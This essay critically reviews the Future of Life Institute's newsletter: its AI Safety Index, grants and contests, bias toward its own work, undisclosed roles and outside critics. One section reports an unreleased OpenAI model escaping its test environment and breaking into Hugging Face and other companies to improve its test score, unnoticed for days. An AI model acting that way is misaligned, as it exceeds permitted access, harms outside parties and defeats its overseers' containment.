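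Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest in summer 2026. Since the previous edition, Meta had improved and xAI had got worse. Three companies failed, one each from the United States, Europe and China, and the French company Mistral came last. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also found that even the leaders were retreating from earlier promises. Axios reported that the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

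The graders are independent of the companies, but some have ties to FLI's campaigns. Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement, and both he and Encode endorsed the Declaration. FLI did not mention these connections in the July item. They don't make the grades wrong, and Russell is one of the best-known researchers in the field, but a reader could reasonably want to know that people who support a ban on superintelligence helped grade the companies trying to build it.

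FLI asked readers only to explore the full results. It gave no evidence in the item that the Index had led any company to change its practices, and Meta's improvement could have other causes.

### Grants, fellowships and contests

From early on, the newsletter has advertised FLI funding that some of its readers can get. In April 2015 Galef reported that reviewers had invited about a quarter of the nearly 300 applicants for the Musk-funded research grants to submit full proposals. That summer FLI gave roughly $7 million to 37 projects, or about one applicant in eight.

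FLI later made fellowships its regular offer. Since 2021, it has funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on technical AI existential safety, meaning ways to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It added a doctoral fellowship on US–China AI governance in 2024. In the November 2025 issue, it advertised postdoctoral fellowships with an $80,000 annual stipend and a separate research fund.

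The contests are closer to campaigning. The Keep the Future Human contest of autumn 2025 offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that conveyed the ideas in Aguirre's essay of the same name, so entrants were competing to spread FLI's own argument. In March 2026 FLI ran a much smaller contest, with prizes of $100 to $500 for memes based on an essay about AI and cancer by its futures director, Emilia Javorsky. Some prizes depended on how many likes a meme received.

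FLI's Digital Media Accelerator also funds people who make online content about AI. FLI recommends videos by several such creators in the newsletter, including Siliconversations and Digital Engine, which it calls "our friends". It doesn't say in those items whether it paid for any of the videos, and it should, because readers may take the recommendations for independent endorsements.

Calls for applications have become rarer in 2026, at least in the issues compared here:

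| Issue month | What readers could apply for or win |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships |
| October 2025 | Doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships; contest with $100,000+ in prizes |
| November 2025 | Postdoctoral fellowships |
| January 2026 | Nothing |
| February 2026 | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Meme prizes |
| July 2026 | Nothing |
| August 2026 | Nothing |

Part of this is seasonal, because fellowship deadlines fall between November and January. But grants have also disappeared from the newsletter's headlines. Within a few months in 2024, headlines or summaries in FLI's archive covered a $4 million grants programme, a $1.5 million grant and a $50,000 contest. The summaries of the eleven issues from January to November 2026 mention no grant, fellowship or contest, even in the autumn.

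FLI still gives grants, including some to religious projects in 2026. Older grants were also still producing results. In May, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) marked the end of an 18-month project with FLI on AI and global risk. But the newsletter now carries less news of funding that readers could apply for, and campaigns such as the Assembly have taken the most prominent places.

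## Its slant: what it selects, how it frames events and what critics say

FLI's newsletter leans towards FLI's own work and towards bad news about AI. More than half of the items in five recent issues are mainly about FLI, and none of the rest is mainly about something useful that AI has done. FLI also tends to describe events a little more strongly than its own facts support.

### What gets in

In the table below, an item counts as FLI's own work if its main subject is something that FLI, its staff or its founders made, ran, funded or received. The monthly list of podcast guests counts as one item.

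| Issue month | Items | FLI's own work | FLI's own work in The Big Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11 | 9 | 1 of 3 |
| March 2026 | 9 | 7 | 2 of 3 |
| May 2026 | 9 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| August 2026 | 8 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 45 | 26 | 6 of 15 |

FLI's own work makes up 58% of the items, or between 53% and 60% depending on how one sorts three doubtful cases. In November FLI reported that its national security lead had gone on CNN to discuss the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. That item is in the FLI column because it is about the CNN appearance, but it could count as news, as could a May item on *Endgame*, a podcast series from *The Observer* that FLI supports. Another May item, on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, is in the news column, although it quotes FLI's head of religious outreach, recommends his magazine essay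 and ends with FLI's grants to religious projects.

The share fell from 82% in November 2025 to 38% in August 2026. This may not be a trend, because FLI gave the whole September issue to its own Pro-Human Assembly.

Outside news makes up a larger share of the lead items, nine of fifteen, than of Heads Up, where two-thirds of the items are FLI's own. Even so, three of the five issues open with an FLI launch: the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, a policy framework called A Better Path for AI in May, and the lawsuit tracker Exhibit AI in August.

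FLI is open about featuring its own work. Its newsletter page lists "Our work" first among the things subscribers can expect. The slant towards bad news is less obvious. In 2023 Jones welcomed readers by promising news on how technologies are transforming the world "for better and worse". By September 2025 FLI had dropped that phrase from the email, although it is still on the newsletter page.

The shorter line suits the contents, since the 19 outside items cover cyberattacks, military AI, lawsuits, regulation and warnings from well-known people. FLI does want some kinds of AI. In November it promoted a talk in which Tegmark argued for helpful "Tool AI", and its March item on Javorsky's cancer essay described how AI could contribute to a cure. But the essay's other theme was that AI companies had failed to deliver one. A newsletter about extreme risks need not cover useful products, but someone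 who read nothing else about AI would get a one-sided view of it.

FLI is less careful in its teasers than in the items themselves, so people who only skim the email get the stronger version of its claims. A May teaser referred to an executive order "that David Sacks killed". In the item, FLI wrote that a phone call from Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, had "reportedly" stopped the order. In August FLI advertised Exhibit AI as tracking "every AI harms lawsuit", then gave a figure of 200 or more cases "already being tracked". In the same list of teasers, FLI wrote that Meta was settling for $17 billion, but in the item it wrote "up to" $17.1 billion.

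### The OpenAI incident and "Pacing the Frontier"

FLI led its July 2026 issue with a security failure at OpenAI. It wrote that an unreleased OpenAI model had left its test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of several other companies. The model was looking for answers that would improve its score on the test, and nobody had asked it to do this. By FLI's account, OpenAI took several days to notice, and by then Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI.

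If those facts are right, the incident deserved the top place. FLI then added several claims that vary in strength.

One was that the same acts by a person would "unquestionably be a crime". That is fair if the person deliberately breaks into a company's computers. But such crimes usually depend on intent, and it is unclear whose intent would matter when a model does something its developers didn't ask for. FLI's conclusion that the law hadn't caught up with AI is more convincing for criminal law than for civil law, under which a victim can sue a company for carelessness without showing that it meant harm. By November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is not yet known whether the plaintiffs will win.

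FLI also passed on an allegation from "insiders" that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and suggested that, "frighteningly", this might only be the first such case to become public. This part of the item is one of the most alarming but also the weakest, because FLI did not name the insiders in the text or describe the earlier cases.

FLI used the incident to introduce a video by Aguirre about his essay *Control Inversion*, and wrote that no AI company had yet worked out how to guarantee meaningful human control. That is very likely true, since a guarantee is a high standard. The July incident only partly supports Aguirre's larger thesis that superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. The incident is good evidence that a capable model can do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal, and that OpenAI's containment and monitoring failed. But better containment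 might have prevented it, and one failure can't show whether any containment would hold a much more capable system.

When *Control Inversion* came out in November 2025, FLI called it "a new study" whose "findings" corrected a dangerous assumption. At other times FLI has presented it as an essay, which is the better word because it is an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The headline also calls the incident "The most urgent warning shot yet". People in AI safety use "warning shot" for a limited accident that alerts the world to a larger danger. FLI described the incident as the latest in a worrying series, but didn't list the others or explain why this one was more urgent.

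The next item in the July issue covered "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

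FLI accurately summed up the request in the issue's subtitle as one for "a slowdown option". But after describing the letter, it ran a block quotation that began "A verifiable pause is technically feasible and politically popular". The signatories had asked for help developing the tools, which suggests that they thought the existing ones weren't good enough. Both can be true if "feasible" means feasible after more work, but a hurried reader could think that 1,300 AI employees had said a pause was already possible.

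FLI, which itself demands a pause, made a similar change when it wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "suggested a pause may be needed". Anthropic had suggested only a conditional slowdown. OpenAI, as quoted by Transformer, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

The item also leaves out why executives might like the idea. An international limit would slow a company's competitors too, so signing the letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an executive than stopping alone would be.

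### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 FLI reported on a controversy in which its own chair took part. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Tegmark signed as "Founder and Chair, Future of Life Institute".

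The signatories are a strange mixture. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and the law professor Lawrence Lessig along with Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Within a week, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 signatories.

FLI put "backlash against Anthropic IPO" first in its summary of the November issue. It is unclear from the summary whether FLI told readers that Tegmark was part of the backlash. FLI should have told them, even if only in half a sentence. FLI was already interested in the share sale before the statement, though, since the previous issue, dated 5 November, was headlined "What Anthropic's IPO reveals".

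The backlash did not put investors off. About a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the first day of trading, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, which Hiscott and Hendrycks call a record.

Constantin writes that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as an advantage. The Center also says that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

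Anthropic has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Amodei's objection to slowing down alone is that rivals would carry on, which is also an argument against promising a unilateral pause. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether Anthropic makes its competitors more careful or makes them hurry. Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, and the company has a very large financial interest in the view that it makes competitors more careful.

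Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, a bill on large AI models. After they amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53.

Tegmark's signature does not contradict FLI's AI Safety Index, whose graders had put Anthropic among the top three companies four months earlier. The Index compares companies with one another, and FLI described the results as "largely disappointing".

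The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was open with its newsletter readers about its own part. Hiscott and Hendrycks told them that the statement "was led by CAIS". The Center was less open in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), where it began by describing itself as having "joined a rare coalition" to sign.

In March 2026 FLI told newsletter readers that "a remarkably broad coalition" was behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It did not mention in that item that it had coordinated the Declaration, which its home page lists among its recent projects. Two months later FLI quoted Will Jones, its head of religious outreach, as saying that the Pope's encyclical "mirrors and champions" many of the Declaration's principles. That item also didn't mention FLI's role, so readers could have thought that the Pope was echoing an independent movement.

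Whether the newsletter discloses FLI's role in a document matters more than how many of its items are about FLI. Readers can see that FLI is promoting itself when it lists its podcast guests, but they can't allow for its interest in a document unless they know FLI organised it.

### Critics of FLI and its cause

The critics below object to FLI's pause letter, to the movement around it or to the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but they don't discuss the newsletter.

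Many critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Politicians have limited time, and discussing superintelligence leaves them less of it for biased software or surveillance. They also argue that a distant danger is convenient for AI companies, because discussing it does them little harm and makes their products sound powerful.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. FLI's 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models, to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", which was not the paper's subject. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* describes the reaction and notes that the critics, who weren't defending the AI industry, also wanted dramatic changes.

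Tegmark told Reuters at the time that people should take short-term and long-term risks seriously. He added that citing researchers for one sentence didn't imply that they endorsed the whole letter. That is reasonable, but it justifies a citation only if the cited work supports the sentence.

The newsletter's contents partly answer the charge of distraction. At least five of the 19 outside items are mainly about harm that is already happening, including the death of a civilian in an AI-enabled strike, terrorists' use of chatbots and the case against Meta over child safety. The introduction to Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that the debate over doomsday has overshadowed AI weapons that are killing people now. That complaint fits FLI less well than it fits some others, because FLI steadily covers military AI.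 But the critics of 2023 still have a point about bias, since none of the 45 items is mainly about discrimination by AI systems.

Critics also object to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Space War quotes Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, calling it "eugenics under a different name". The philosopher Nick Bostrom once listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children as an existential risk, which is part of the background to this accusation. Bostrom has denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term. The accusation is about longtermists and is poor evidence about FLI's policies.

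A better objection to longtermism is that counting trillions of possible future people can make even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh any amount of suffering today. Defenders of FLI's cause can reply that the risk matters even if only the roughly eight billion people alive now are counted, since a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But if the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and nobody knows how to measure the probability.

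Sceptics say the whole concern is speculative. No one has observed a superintelligence, and believers can treat a year without disaster as luck and any small accident as a warning. In 2023 Jones offered readers a piece on "why we're living in the movie Don't Look Up", in which politicians ignore astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. Astronomers can calculate a comet's path, so the comparison works only if the danger from AI is similarly well established, which the sceptics dispute.

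FLI and its supporters can answer that data on extinction would come too late to use, and that evidence for some steps of the argument is accumulating. The OpenAI incident is an example, because in 2023 it was easier to dismiss the idea that a model might attack outside companies without being told to. But getting from there to human extinction still takes a long chain of reasoning, and FLI sometimes writes as if the question were settled. In November 2025 it described a podcast episode as explaining "why building superintelligence = human extinction".

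Finally, some people think that interested parties are manufacturing the alarm. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a three-sentence statement from Beijing making this claim. China's government has its own interest in the matter, since a global slowdown would also restrict Chinese companies. Critics have separately accused Anthropic of what Bloomberg calls "doom marketing", or advertising a product by stressing how dangerous it is. If they are right, FLI is giving free publicity to the companies it wants to stop.

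The strongest version of the charge against FLI itself is about money and repetition. FLI can organise a declaration, commission a poll, buy advertisements and support a podcast, then report all four to its subscribers. These may look like separate signs of public concern, although FLI is behind them all.

FLI's defenders can point out that many people alarmed about AI don't depend on its money. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies that a slowdown would restrict, and many of them probably own shares. FLI also has little money by the industry's standards. Anthropic's share sale raised about 10,000 times the $8 million that FLI was prepared to spend on its advertising campaign, although Anthropic will spend most of the proceeds on things other than politics.

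This is a good reply to the idea that FLI invented the concern, but it doesn't excuse FLI for leaving its own role out of an item. FLI can disclose its role, as it did in May 2026 when it introduced *Endgame* by telling readers it was "proud to support" the series.
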